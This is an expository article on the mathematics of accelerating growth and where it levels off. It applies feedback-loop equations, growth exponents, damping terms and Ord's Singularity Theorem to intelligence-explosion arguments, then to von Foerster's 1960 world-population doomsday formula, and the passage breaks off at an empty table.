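# Why accelerating growth levels off: plateaus, limits and halts in the growth of intelligence

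## What accelerating growth is and how it can end

In accelerating growth, a quantity increases faster as it gets larger. More parents have more children, and one discovery may make the next one easier. Such growth comes from a feedback loop, a process whose output raises its own later rate of output. Some loops weaken, and the quantity settles at a plateau, a level at which growth is negligible. Others continue at a steadier pace or stop abruptly.

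Machine intelligence is the case of accelerating growth that now draws the most attention. AI companies already use AI systems to write code and run experiments for the next AI systems. Researchers call this recursive self-improvement, whether the machines do a little of the work or all of it. If this feedback is strong enough, machine intelligence might rise rapidly to far beyond the human level in an intelligence explosion. The explosion need not be infinite, and most of the disagreement is over how far it would go before something slowed it down.

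### Good's argument and the halving series

The idea goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), by the statistician I. J. Good. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better machines, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow.

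In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) explained why this repeats. A machine more intelligent than humans can design a better machine than any humans can design. So if humans designed the first such machine, it can design one better than itself. The same reasoning applies to its successor, and if each machine does design a better one, the result is a sequence of ever more intelligent machines.

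Good's argument does not specify how large each improvement is or how long it takes. A sequence can rise forever and still stay below a fixed limit. For example, the sequence 1, 1½, 1¾, 1⅞ and so on, in which each increase is half the previous one, never reaches 2.

In *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, Ray Solomonoff (1985) assumed that the speed of progress in computing depends on the number of computer scientists. At the time, the computing power a dollar could buy was doubling about every four years. Once there are as many artificial computer scientists as human ones, the doubling time falls to two years. Cheaper computing then makes it possible to run more artificial scientists, who make computing cheaper still.

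Most later writers use a simpler version with rounder numbers. Eliezer Yudkowsky gave it in 1996, in a passage that Chalmers quotes. Suppose that computing speed doubles for every two years of research, and that computers of human ability take the research over. The first doubling takes two years. The researchers now run twice as fast, so they get through the next two years' worth of work in one year, and the doubling after that takes six months. The total is

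2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years,

by which time the speed has passed every finite level. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, credits this series to Solomonoff, whose essay contains the mechanism but different figures. In Solomonoff's own equations the date of infinity depends on spending. If the yearly budget would buy, at the starting price, machines equal to the whole human community of computer scientists, infinity arrives after 4.62 years. With a tenth of that budget it takes 11.11 years, and with a hundredth, 21.51 years. So a budget a hundred times smaller makes the wait less than five times longer.

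The series describes what Chalmers calls a speed explosion, in which machines think faster but need not become more intelligent. He treats this as logically independent of Good's explosion, but the two can combine. If each generation of machines is twice as fast and 10% more intelligent, both speed and intelligence exceed every finite level within the same four years.

The tenth doubling in the series has to take about a day and a half, and the twentieth about two minutes. If a doubling of speed requires somebody to design, manufacture and install new chips, the pattern must fail long before the fourth year is up. But we can't tell from the sum alone whether it fails after three doublings, which would be an eightfold speed-up, or after fifteen, which would be a speed-up of more than thirty thousand times.

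### The growth exponent

A single equation covers most of the cases that matter here:

dA/dt = kA^p

A is capability, meaning whatever quantity is growing: intelligence, computing efficiency, population or knowledge. The left-hand side is the rate at which A increases. The constant k sets the overall pace, and the growth exponent p fixes how strongly the present level of A feeds back into its own growth. (Ord writes this exponent as r.)

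The value of p determines how much the yearly gain rises when A doubles. With p = 1 the gain also doubles, so the percentage growth rate stays constant and growth is exponential. With p = ½ the gain rises by only 41%, so A grows by a larger amount each year but its percentage growth rate falls. With p = 2 the gain quadruples, so the percentage growth rate rises as A grows, and growth is super-exponential.

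Every curve in the following table starts at A = 1 with a growth rate of 10% a year, or very nearly 10% for the S-curve in the last row.

| Rule | Year 5 | Year 9 | Year 20 | Year 50 | Year 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0 (straight line) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 3 | 6 | 11 |
| p = ½ | 1.56 | 2.10 | 4 | 12.3 | 36 |
| p = 1 (exponential) | 1.65 | 2.46 | 7.4 | 148 | 22,026 |
| p = 2 | 2 | 10 | infinite at year 10 | – | – |
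| S-curve with limit 100 | 1.64 | 2.42 | 6.9 | 60 | 99.6 |

The row for p = 2 gives the halving series again. A reaches 2 after five years, 4 after another two and a half, and 8 after another one and a quarter, and the full series of intervals adds up to ten years. In this equation, any p above 1, even 1.001, makes A infinite at a finite date. This is called singular growth, after "singularity", the mathematical term for a point where a quantity becomes infinite.

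Super-exponential growth that follows other equations need not reach infinity in finite time. Ord gives the example of a capability that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next, 30% in the next and so on. After a year it has multiplied about 310 times and its growth rate is still rising, but it stays finite at every future date. A rising growth rate is therefore weaker evidence of a coming singularity than it appears.

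A low exponent slows growth but doesn't impose a ceiling. With p = −1, each doubling of A halves the yearly gain, but A still grows roughly as the square root of time, so it eventually passes every level. The equation needs something more to produce a curve that levels off.

The classic addition gives the S-curve, or logistic curve:

dA/dt = kA − kA²/K

K is the growth limit, a finite level that the curve approaches but does not cross. The subtracted part is a damping term. In the table's example K is 100, so when A is 1 the damping term cancels a hundredth of the growth, too little to notice. It cancels half when A is 50, and would cancel all of it if A reached 100. The curve stops getting steeper at its inflection point, which comes at half the limit, around year 46. The S-curve and the exponential differ by less than 2% at year 9, but by a factor of more than two hundred by year 100.

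### Why the dispute is not about infinity

Few people who write equations that reach infinity believe that growth will become infinite. *An overview of models of technological singularity*, by Anders Sandberg, lists nine meanings of "singularity". One is progress that becomes infinite in finite time, which it notes few, if any, find plausible. Ord is not sure that anyone working in the field expects it. In the same essay in which he derived the infinity, Solomonoff wrote that an infinity in science usually means that the equations stop being valid before they reach it. He settled for a growth factor of at least 100 over eleven years.

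Some of the confusion comes from the word "singularity", which has several meanings. Chalmers separates a loose sense (technological change so rapid that its consequences become unpredictable), a strict sense (speed and intelligence go to infinity) and a moderate sense (Good's intelligence explosion, whether or not it goes to infinity). Sandberg's list of meanings also includes the inflection point of an S-curve, where progress begins to slow down. Two people who both expect a singularity can therefore disagree about whether progress will speed up or slow down after it.

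Physics gives the most general reason to rule out infinite growth. Chalmers points to relativity, quantum mechanics and the finite supply of energy. In *Can Intelligence Explode?* (2012), the computer scientist Marcus Hutter agrees that physical law probably forbids a singularity in the strict sense. But Chalmers thinks human thought is unlikely to be anywhere near the physical limits, and Hutter thinks the same of present computers, so an explosion could go enormously far before reaching them. Hutter adds, however, that engineering difficulties and other obstacles may end the process well before then.

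The fact that nothing grows to infinity is therefore only a weak objection to the singular models. Ord defends them by arguing that such a curve may describe only a short stretch of time and still cover many orders of magnitude of capability. Sandberg similarly argues that a model can fit present and near-future growth but stop applying later. World population, for example, followed a curve headed for infinity until about 1970 and then left it, according to several authors. Where machine intelligence would leave such a curve, and why, remains in dispute.

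### Four ways for acceleration to end

"The acceleration will end" can mean several things, some of which are compatible with very fast growth. We can compare these meanings using the halving series after its fourth doubling. By then, three and three-quarter years have passed, the machines are 16 times as fast as at the start, and the last doubling took three months.

**A limit on the level.** Suppose that no chip of the available kind can run more than 20 times as fast as the original. Speed then levels off as it approaches that limit. An S-curve ends this way, but the earlier growth need not have been exponential. Ord notes that a damping term can also make super-exponential growth level off. The damping could come from a system approaching some kind of perfection. It could also come from the system becoming too large or complex to improve further, in which case the plateau may be far below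 the optimum.

**A limit on the yearly gain.** Now suppose there is no ceiling, but each further three months adds only as much speed as the last three months did, which was 8 units. The curve becomes a straight line that rises by 32 units a year. Speed triples in the first year on the line, but grows by only about 10% in the tenth. The percentage keeps shrinking after that, though the machines never stop getting faster.

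If growth instead reaches **a limit on its percentage rate**, it becomes exponential. The acceleration has ended only in the sense that the percentage rate no longer rises. If speed keeps doubling every three months, for example, it still multiplies by 16 every year and by about a trillion in ten years.

Ord considers a minimum generation time a particularly likely cause of the last two endings. Generation time is how long one trip round the feedback loop takes. In AI research, a system can rewrite the software around it within seconds, but training a better model takes months, and developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology takes decades. AI might shorten each of these a good deal, but Ord expects each to reach some minimum. Once the loop can get no shorter, growth is linear if each trip adds a fixed amount and exponential if each trip adds a fixed proportion.

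Ord finds the exponential outcome quite plausible, and sketches a sequence in which growth meets more than one limit. Human research first drives exponential growth. Automation then shortens the loop, and growth becomes super-exponential for a while. Once the loop reaches its minimum length, growth settles into a much steeper exponential, until capability approaches a growth limit and the curve flattens. Growth as steep as the trillionfold increase in a decade described above cannot last long in a finite world, which suggests why the sketch includes this last phase.

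Growth can **halt outright** for a reason that the growth equation does not contain. Chalmers calls such reasons defeaters and names disasters, disinclination and active prevention. For example, a nuclear war might destroy the technology, or people or their machines might decide against going further. Hutter considers disinclination the most likely defeater, though not a very likely one. Earlier growth data may show no sign of a coming halt, whereas a damping term has at least a faint effect on the data beforehand. A halt may also be temporary. The possible policies Ord mentions include enforced pauses at set levels of capability, which would be halts, and legal limits on how much capability may increase per month, which would restrict growth without stopping it.

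Of these endings, only a limit on the level and an outright halt produce a plateau. Someone who predicts that self-improving AI "will hit limits" may mean a limit on the growth rate, which would still allow AI to far exceed human abilities.

### Two other horizons

Writers sometimes call a growth limit a ceiling or a horizon, but "horizon" also has other, unrelated meanings in writing on AI. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, reports a "time horizon" for each model, based on how long tasks take a skilled human. A model with a two-hour time horizon completes about half of the tasks that take such a person two hours. A longer time horizon therefore means a more capable model, and Ord notes that time horizons have been rising exponentially or faster.

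The term "event horizon" comes from black holes, where it means the boundary from behind which nothing returns. Chalmers mentions an "event horizon" school of thought about the singularity, associated with the novelist Vernor Vinge, and Sandberg lists Vinge's idea as a "prediction horizon", beyond which people cannot foresee events from what they know today. Hutter uses the term for a point of no return, comparing humanity to a spaceship whose engines are too weak to pull away. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* in June 2025 that "we are past the event horizon", and Fortune (2025) took him to mean the point at which AI begins to improve itself. All of these are moments in time, whereas a growth limit is a height on the curve, so humanity could have passed them all and still be heading for a plateau, high or low.

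## The mathematics of a feedback loop that converges

The equation dA/dt = kA^p gives straight lines, exponentials and curves that reach infinity, but no value of p makes it level off. A model of a plateau has to allow other relationships between capability and growth. Ord uses the more general form

dA/dt = f(A)

in which f(A) is the speed at which capability rises once it has reached the level A. If we know f and the starting level, we can work out the whole curve, including whether it ends in a plateau.

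### Two conditions for infinity

Time is distance divided by speed, so a small rise dA takes a time of dA/f(A). Adding up all the small rises from the starting level A₀ gives the time in which A passes every finite level:

t* = ∫ dA / f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

Ord derives two conditions for singular growth from this. The positivity condition is that f stays above zero at every level from A₀ upwards. The blow-up condition is that the integral converges, which means the times add up to a finite total.

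Blow-up occurs if all the doublings of A together take a finite time. This happens when f(A) = A², because each doubling takes half as long as the one before. When f(A) = A, every doubling takes equally long, so the total time is infinite. The function f(A) = A log A lies between the two. Starting from A = 2, the tenth doubling takes about a tenth of a unit of time and the hundredth about a hundredth. These times shrink toward zero, but their total is still infinite because the sum 1 + ½ + ⅓ + ¼ + … grows without limit. A therefore stays finite at every date, growing as a double exponential, in which the exponent itself grows exponentially. Raising the logarithm to any power above 1, even 1.01, shortens the later doublings enough to make the total time finite, so blow-up occurs again.

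A plateau appears when the positivity condition fails. If f falls to zero at some level, A slows down as it approaches that level and can't get past it. If f is negative above that level, the plateau is also stable, because A falls back whenever something pushes it higher.

Growth can continue even after its rate, f(A), falls close to zero. Suppose that f(A) = (A − 10)² + 0.01, with time in years, and that A starts at 1. A rises at first by 81 a year, but by the time it reaches 10 the rate has dropped to 0.01 a year, which looks like a plateau. A then speeds up again and becomes infinite after 31 years, 29 of them spent between 9 and 11. If the 0.01 in the formula is changed to −0.01, A instead converges to 9.9. After ten years the two curves are still close, at 9.94 and 9.87. As Ord notes, faster growth elsewhere can make up for slow growth over one stretch, provided that f never reaches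 zero.

### Diminishing returns without a plateau

When ideas get harder to find, growth in the standard models slows down but never stops, although people often expect it to level off.

Many recent models of self-improving AI start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Ord gives it as

dA/dt = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is their productivity. The exponent λ is at most 1, and a value below 1 means that researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so doubling their number less than doubles progress. The exponent β is above zero and represents the growing difficulty of finding new ideas. It gives A an exponent below 1, so if the number of researchers stays the same, A grows more slowly than exponentially.

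The result changes once AI systems do the research. Suppose that A is now the computational efficiency of the AI, meaning how much research it gets out of a given amount of computing power. The amount of research labour is then L = C × A, where C is the computing power available. With C constant, putting this into Jones's equation gives a growth exponent of

p = 1 + λ − β

For example, λ = 0.8 and β = 0.5 give p = 1.3, and A reaches infinity at a finite date. With the same λ and β = 1.2, p is 0.6 and growth is slower than exponential. The sign of λ − β has to be measured, but neither sign produces a plateau, because f stays above zero however large β is.

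Mathematically, a curve of this kind never levels off, but it can rise slowly enough to look flat. If p = −9 and A starts at 1, rising at first by 1 unit a year, A reaches 2 after 102 years and 4 after about 105,000 years. Ord's table of growth rates goes as far as p = −999, at which A would take roughly 10^298 years to reach 2.

Ord traces this to the power law, which is scale-free. Each doubling of A changes the speed of growth by the same factor, whether A is 1 or a billion, so the formula contains no special level at which growth could end. He regards the absence of a halt as a by-product of this simple formula, and notes that more flexible equations easily produce plateaus. We therefore can't infer a growth limit from evidence of diminishing returns, or rule one out because a power law fits the evidence.

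### Damping terms

The logistic equation, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, can be solved exactly by comparing A with the room that remains below the limit, K − A. The ratio A/(K − A) rises for two reasons, since A gets larger and the room gets smaller, and the two effects add up to a constant percentage rate of k. The solution is therefore

A/(K − A) = A₀/(K − A₀) × e^(kt)

In the earlier example with a limit of 100, the ratio starts at 1/99. It reaches 1 at the inflection point in year 46, and 99 in year 92, when A is 99. From then on, the gap between A and the limit shrinks tenfold every 23 years. The ratio keeps growing exponentially forever, but its growth produces smaller and smaller increases in A.

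Damping can tame a curve that is heading for infinity in the same way. Take p = 2 and add a limit of 1,000:

dA/dt = A²(1 − A/1000), starting from A = 1

Without the bracket, A would be 1/(1 − t), which is infinite at t = 1. With the bracket, the time at which A reaches a given level is

t = 1 − 1/A + (1/1000) × ln(999A/(1000 − A))

The part 1 − 1/A is the time that the undamped curve needs, and the logarithm is the delay that the damping adds.

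| Level of A | Time without damping | Time with damping | Share of growth cancelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.9000 | 0.9023 | 1% |
| 100 | 0.9900 | 0.9947 | 10% |
| 500 | 0.9980 | 1.0049 | 50% |
| 900 | 0.9989 | 1.0080 | 90% |
| 990 | 0.9990 | 1.0105 | 99% |
| 1,000 | 0.9990 | never | 100% |

The damped curve reaches every level up to 990 at most about 0.012 units of time after the undamped curve. If one unit of time is ten years, A takes nine years to get from 1 to 10, another year to reach 500, and only three more weeks to reach 990. The curves differ more if we compare their levels at the same moment. At t = 0.99 the undamped curve is at 100 and the damped one is at 70, because a small delay makes a large difference in height on such a steep curve.

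The damped explosion's percentage growth rate peaks at 500, and its curve is steepest at 667, two-thirds of the limit. The S-curve is steepest at half the limit, so the damped explosion keeps steepening for longer and has less room left to grow when the steepening stops.

The height of the limit hardly affects when A levels off. If we raise the limit from a thousand to a million, A passes its halfway point at t = 1.00001, slightly earlier than the 1.0049 in the table, although the halfway point is now a thousand times as high. By then the undamped growth is so fast that another factor of a thousand takes almost no time. For the S-curve, with growth of 10% a year, the same change delays the halfway point by 69 years. Someone might therefore correctly predict when a super-exponential process will level off but have no idea at what height.

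The form of the damping also affects how early the slowdown becomes noticeable. One option Ord suggests is to subtract f(A)²/K from f(A), which has the same form as the damping in the logistic equation. If f(A) = A², A levels off at the square root of K, so a plateau at 1,000 requires K to be a million. At A = 100, this damping cancels only 1% of the growth, while the damping in the table cancels 10%. The slowdown therefore becomes noticeable later, even though both curves start alike and end at the same level. In general, Ord writes the damping as a separate function g(A), which is almost zero at the start and grows to equal f(A) at the limit.

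In all these examples, A gets ever closer to its limit but never reaches it, because near the limit its speed falls in proportion to the remaining gap. If the speed fell in proportion to the square root of the gap instead, A would reach the limit. For example, when the speed equals the square root of the gap, a gap of 100 closes in 20 units of time. The integral of 1/f, taken up to the limit instead of up to infinity, gives the time A needs to get there, which is infinite in the first case and finite in the second.

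### The resistive term

In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson published online a set of comments on Vernor Vinge's idea of the singularity. The physicist and novelist Gregory Benford wrote in his comment that "every singularity can be made non-singular by a simple resistive term", and that there is always such a term. He meant that nothing works perfectly, so glitches and failures of power or support would interrupt the process.

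But resistance doesn't always keep A from becoming infinite. If we subtract A/2 from the undamped A² in the example, A still becomes infinite, at t = 1.39 instead of t = 1. If we subtract half of A², it does so at t = 2. To prevent this, the resistance has to grow until it cancels all, or nearly all, of the growth, as A³/1000 does in the damped equation. Occasional glitches are too weak to do that, and a loop that stands still half of the time just takes twice as long to reach infinity.

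Nielsen (1998), in *Singularity*, made a similar objection without equations, pointing out that interruptions may be only temporary and that a superintelligence might get around them. Benford's remark is mathematically right in that a suitable term always exists, but the equations give no reason to think that the glitches he had in mind amount to such a term.

### Knowledge and computer speed

The models so far have a single quantity that feeds back on itself. In *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, the roboticist Hans Moravec (1999) separated the world's knowledge, W, from the speed of its computers, V. He assumed that each added unit of knowledge multiplies computer speed by the same factor, so that V = e^W. If a constant number of humans add to knowledge at a steady pace, W grows linearly and V grows exponentially, as in Moore's law, the regular doubling of chips'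 computing power.

In the version that he considered most realistic, computers contribute to research as well, in proportion to their speed:

dW/dt = 1 + V

The 1 stands for the humans. Since V = e^W, the speed of computers then follows

dV/dt = V + V²

which makes V = 1/(e^(−t) − 1), and this is infinite at t = 0. The logistic equation with a growth rate and a limit of 1 is dV/dt = V − V², and its solution is V = 1/(e^(−t) + 1). Only a sign differs. At t = −5 the two values of V are within 1.5% of each other, and both curves look exponential. At t = −1 they are 0.58 and 0.27. At t = 0 one is infinite and the other is halfway to its plateau. In Moravec's equation the squared term is the help that computers give to research, while in the logistic equation it is the obstacle that comes with size.

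Moravec called V = e^W "surely too optimistic". It would hold if innovations were independent, as when a better algorithm halves the work and a better circuit separately doubles the speed. But new knowledge often makes older knowledge obsolete, and searching through a larger store of it may take more computation. He therefore tried weaker links between knowledge and speed. The model still reached infinity in finite time when he replaced W in the exponent with its square root or its fourth root. Growth slowed to an exponential only when he set V = W.

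We can weaken the link further than Moravec did. The table leaves out the humans, so dW/dt = V, and its first two rows have diminishing returns to knowledge.

| Speed as a function of knowledge | Growth of speed over time |
|---|---|
| V = log W | slower and slower: below 17 after a million units of time |
| V = √W | a straight line |
| V = W | exponential |
| V = W² | infinite at a finite date |
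| V = e^W | infinite at a finite date |

The outcomes vary enormously, although each row describes the same loop, in which computers do research and research speeds up computers. If returns diminish as a power law, V = W^q with q below 1, growth is slower than exponential. So how plausible an explosion seems depends a good deal on whether one thinks a discovery adds a fixed amount to capability or multiplies it. Stronger feedback can easily arise, as in Moravec's case for V = W², which supposes that both the power of each computer and the number of computers grow in proportion to knowledge.

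Still, no row of the table levels off. To get a plateau, we have to limit how much knowledge can increase speed, for example with V = 100W/(W + 100). Speed then approaches 100 as knowledge grows. Research continues on this plateau, and knowledge keeps growing at close to 100 units per unit of time, but the new knowledge makes computers almost no faster.

### On the border of infinity

Moravec returned to the subject four years later to find out exactly where the infinity sets in. In *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (2003), Moravec wrote the growth exponent as (n + 1)/n. For a start at 1, the solution is

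x(t) = (n/(n − t))^n

which is infinite at t = n. An exponent of 2 means n = 1, an exponent of 1.1 means n = 10 and an exponent of 1.001 means n = 1,000. If growth starts at 10% a year, the infinite dates are year 10, year 100 and year 10,000. As the exponent approaches 1 the date recedes without limit, and the curve turns into an ordinary exponential. A singularity due in year 10,000 has no practical meaning, since even ordinary growth of 10% a year would multiply A by more than 10^400 before then.

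He then tried a function that grows only slightly faster than x, x(1 + log x), and got a double exponential without a singularity. Squaring the factor in brackets brought the singularity back, at t = 1. He could get closer to the boundary between the two cases by multiplying in the logarithm of the logarithm, then the logarithm of that, and so on. Each new factor added another exponential to the growth without producing a singularity.

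The inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred A log A as a description of real progress. According to Ord, Kurzweil thought double exponential growth was already visible in the long-run data, and he found a mathematical singularity unlikely because a finite world can't produce infinite knowledge. Ord gives an argument for the formula that Kurzweil had also used. Suppose A is the number of AI researchers, and each researcher's output is proportional to log A because having more colleagues to learn from makes everyone a little more productive. Their total output is then proportional to A log A. Ord finds this plausible but fragile, since growth would be slower than the formula predicts if ideas became even slightly harder to find.

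Kurzweil's reason for avoiding infinity also counts against his own formula. A double exponential that starts at 10 passes 500 after one unit of time and 20 million after two. After about 4.4 units it passes 10^80, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe. This growth also has to stop in a finite world, but A log A has no term that would stop it.

### Loops that run in rounds

Differential equations treat improvement as continuous, but most real feedback loops run in rounds. An AI model, for example, can help develop the next one only after it is finished. Ord compares this with a microphone that picks up its own loudspeaker. If the two are 30 metres apart, the volume rises in steps of about a tenth of a second, short enough that a continuous equation usually describes the howl well enough. A round of AI development can take months or years, which is long enough for the steps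 to matter.

Suppose A starts at 1 and each round adds A². After successive rounds, A is 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. The continuous version, dA/dt = A², reaches infinity at the end of the first year, but if each round takes a year, A has only doubled by then. If we split the year into ten rounds, each adding A²/10, A reaches 6.1 by the end of the year. Shorter rounds let the gains compound more often, and A reaches infinity only if they compound infinitely often within a finite time.

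If every round takes the same amount of time, growth can't become infinite by any given date, however strong the feedback is, because the loop will have completed a finite number of rounds, each of which added a finite amount. Ord gets the same result from delayed differential equations, in which the current speed of growth depends on what A was a fixed time ago.

This is why he insists on distinguishing generation time from doubling time, which also depends on how much each round achieves. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, … every round takes twelve months, but the doubling time falls from twelve months in the first round to about one month in the fifth, and continues towards zero. The sequence never reaches infinity, though an observer who extrapolated only the doubling time might conclude that it soon would.

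The length of a round can itself change. If AI speeds up the work, later rounds take less time than earlier ones, and infinitely many may fit into a finite period. Ord's Singularity Theorem states when this leads to infinity. Let T₁, T₂, T₃, … be the lengths of the rounds, and consider the amount that A gains in each. A becomes infinite at a finite date if, and only if,

- the lengths of the rounds add up to a finite total, and
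- the gains add up to infinity.

Ord calls these the Zeno condition and the boundlessness condition. (In Zeno's paradox, a runner has to complete infinitely many ever shorter stages.) The proof is short. If the total time is infinite, only finitely many rounds fit before any date, so A is still finite then. If the total gain is finite, A can't rise by more than that, however many rounds there are. If both conditions hold, all the rounds finish by a certain date, and A passes every level before then.

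Two patterns of gains and two patterns of round lengths give four possible combinations. The gains either shrink by a fifth each round (10, 8, 6.4 and so on, which add up to 50) or stay at 10. The rounds either last a year each or halve in length (1, ½, ¼ and so on, which add up to 2 years).

| | Every round takes a year | Rounds take 1, ½, ¼ … years |
|---|---|---|
| Gains of 10, 8, 6.4 … | approaches a total gain of 50 for ever | reaches a total gain of 50 at year 2 |
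| A gain of 10 every time | rises by 10 a year without end | infinite at year 2 |

With shrinking gains and yearly rounds, the total gain is 33.6 after five years, 44.6 after ten and 49.4 after twenty. It plateaus towards 50, with each round closing a fifth of the remaining gap. If the rounds also get shorter, the loop goes through the same levels much faster and reaches 44.6 about 17 hours before the end of year 2. In this idealised case, it completes infinitely many rounds in those last hours, but the total gain still approaches the same limit of 50.

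The theorem also implies that gains can shrink and still add up to infinity. If the nth round adds 10/n (10, 5, 3⅓, 2½ and so on), the total passes 50 after 83 rounds, 100 after 12,367, and eventually every other level. A plateau requires gains that shrink faster than this, so it isn't enough for each improvement to be smaller than the last.

Something similar holds for the length of the rounds. If the machines of the nth generation are n times as fast as those of the first, and the rounds shorten accordingly, they take 1, ½, ⅓, ¼ … years. These add up to infinity, so there is no singularity. If the nth generation is n² times as fast, the rounds add up to only 1.64 years, so there is one. Ord credits Moravec with noticing this difference.

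Strong gains can't compensate for rounds that shorten too slowly. Ord imagines a loop with rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ … years in which every round multiplies A by 2^A. A grows faster than in any of the earlier examples, but it never becomes infinite. In another loop, the nth round adds only 1/n to A, but A does become infinite because the round takes 1/n^1.01 years, very slightly less than in the first loop.

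With numbers put into Ord's second loop, A reaches infinity after about 100 years, a result far from anything physical. A year before that, A has gained only about 460, and each round takes roughly 10^−202 years, far less time than light needs to cross an atom.

Rounds can also make the approach to a limit less smooth. Suppose the damped example with a limit of 1,000 ran in rounds, and the damping in each round depended on the level at its start. A would go from 1 to 2, 6 and 42, and then jump past the limit to about 1,700. Overcrowding can work like this, because a population may grow past what its surroundings can support before the shortage takes effect. No system can overshoot a limit such as 100% accuracy, so for such a limit the damping has to act within the round.

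### A floor under the generation time

Ord expects a minimum generation time. Any minimum, even one second, breaks the Zeno condition, so growth cannot reach infinity at a finite date. How much else the minimum changes depends on how long it is.

Suppose that each round doubles A, that the first takes a year, and that each later round is 10% shorter than the one before. Without a floor on their length, infinitely many rounds fit into ten years, so A becomes infinite at year 10. If no round can be shorter than a month, the rounds reach that floor after 24 doublings, a little over nine years in, when A is about 17 million times its starting level. From then on A grows exponentially, doubling once a month. At year 10, when it would have been infinite without the floor, A is more than 8 billion times its starting level.

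The example follows the later part of Ord's sketch of an intelligence explosion. In phase 0, human research grows exponentially. In phase 1, rounds shorten and growth is super-exponential. In phase 2, rounds have reached the floor and growth is exponential again, but faster than in phase 0. In phase 3, growth approaches a limit. In the example, phase 1 lasts about nine years, and phase 2 lasts little more than a year if the growth limit is a trillion times the starting level. Ord adds that the percentage growth rate must rise more slowly as it nears its maximum towards the end of phase 1. A super-exponential formula that fits the early part of the phase will therefore stop fitting before the phase ends.

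Growth in phase 2 is exponential only because each round multiplies A by a fixed factor, which Ord assumes and doesn't derive. In the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, …, growth is super-exponential even though the rounds never get shorter, because the factor rises each round. If the factor kept rising like that in phase 2, growth there would be super-exponential too, and only the growth limit of phase 3 would end the acceleration.

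### Where the limit enters

In each of these models, the modeller has to choose how f behaves at levels of capability that no system has reached. A power law extends the known pattern to all higher levels, while a damping term brings f down at a level the modeller chooses. We can use mathematics to work out the consequences of either choice, but not to determine which is correct.

*A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (Kendiukhov, 2020) models AI that human engineers at first improve at a steady exponential rate. Once AI is as intelligent as the engineers, it takes over its own engineering, and its intelligence A then grows according to dA/dt = kA². As an illustration, Kendiukhov measures AI by processor performance, which he assumes doubles every 18 months, and puts humans at 100 times the present level. In that case AI catches up after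 about ten years and becomes infinitely intelligent 2.16 years later. Kendiukhov writes that physical limits certainly exist but are so high that he can ignore them.

We can check how much depends on that by adding a damping factor from the takeover onwards. With a limit at ten times the human level, AI is halfway to its limit 2.2 years after the takeover, close to the date when Kendiukhov's model reaches infinity. His date still works as a forecast of rapid change, but AI levels off at ten times the human level instead of growing without limit. With a limit at twice the human level, there is no explosion. Growth drops to half its former speed at the takeover, and AI needs more than four years to get from the human level to 1.9 times that level. So the date is reliable only if the limit is well above the level at which the feedback starts. The model assumes this and does not test it.

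The same kind of choice affects attempts to turn these conditions into safety rules. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025), in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity*, prove that capability I becomes infinite if dI/dt is always at least aI^p, with a positive constant a and p above 1. The latest possible date is

I₀^(1−p) / (a(p − 1))

For the undamped example, this correctly gives t = 1. The premise fails in the damped example because growth near the limit falls below every rule of that form. They also show that caps on electrical power or computing throughput could keep growth low enough for the integral of 1/f to diverge, which rules out a singularity.

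But growth can avoid a singularity without levelling off. Growth at a rate of A log A passes the same test, and so does any exponential growth, even if it doubles every week. Jafari and colleagues distinguish infinite growth from very fast growth, and they describe separate controls that would keep capability below a chosen level. Only those separate controls impose a limit on growth. They say their results also depend on how one measures capability and on the growth being sufficiently regular.

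Writing the speed of growth as f(A) assumes that it depends only on the level of A, so the growth limit stays fixed. In practice people may raise the limit, for instance by building more computers. Suppose that A follows an S-curve, that it would grow at 50% a year without damping, and that its limit rises by 10% a year. A then settles at 80% of the limit, where damping slows its growth to 10% a year, the rate at which people raise the limit.

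## Populations, technologies and projects whose acceleration ended

The equations do not determine where real growth stops, so this section examines processes whose acceleration has already ended. World population is the best documented of them. *Doomsday* (von Foerster, Mora and Amiot, 1960) gave a formula for world population that reached infinity on 13 November 2026. The real population exceeded the formula's predictions for more than thirty years. By the 2026 date, however, growth had been slowing for six decades, and the population was about 8.3 billion.

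### The forecast for 13 November 2026

Biologists usually describe the growth of animal populations with an S-curve. Fruit flies in a milk bottle, for example, multiply until crowding and competition stop the population from growing. Von Foerster and his colleagues, who worked in electrical engineering at the University of Illinois, argued that people may be different because they communicate and form coalitions, until humanity resembles a single player in a game against nature. A larger population may then be better at keeping its members alive, so its growth rate per person would rise with its size instead of falling.

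They fitted this idea to 24 estimates of world population from the past two thousand years. With N for the number of people and t for the calendar year, the result was

N = 1.79 × 10¹¹ / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The bracket is the number of years left until the curve reaches infinity. A constant divided by the time left gives a curve called a hyperbola. The growth exponent here is 2.01, so the curve behaves almost exactly like the earlier examples with p = 2, and each doubling takes about half of the remaining time. In 1960, with 67 years left, the next doubling would have taken 34 years and the one after that 17.

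The curve typically differed from the estimates by about 7%. The date at which it reached infinity had a margin of error of five and a half years either way, so the data could not single out a day. The fraction in that date, 0.87 of a year, does fall in mid-November, but 13 November was also von Foerster's birthday, so the Friday the 13th in the paper's title was probably a joke.

Von Foerster's forecast failed because it relied on the growth rate continuing to rise. An exponential forecast, with a constant growth rate, would have done well. The formula puts growth in 1960 at 1.48% a year. If the population of three billion had kept growing at that rate, it would have reached about 8.1 billion by the predicted doomsday. The real number is about 8.3 billion, according to Popular Science's *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (2026). Some press reports, including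 UA.News' *November 13 marked the date of humanity's collapse predicted by von Foerster* (2026) and The News International's *November 13 doomsday prediction* (2026), wrongly call the forecast exponential, although no exponential reaches infinity on any date.

The real figures in the following table are rounded UN estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Real population (billions) | Yearly growth in the formula |
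|---|---|---|---|
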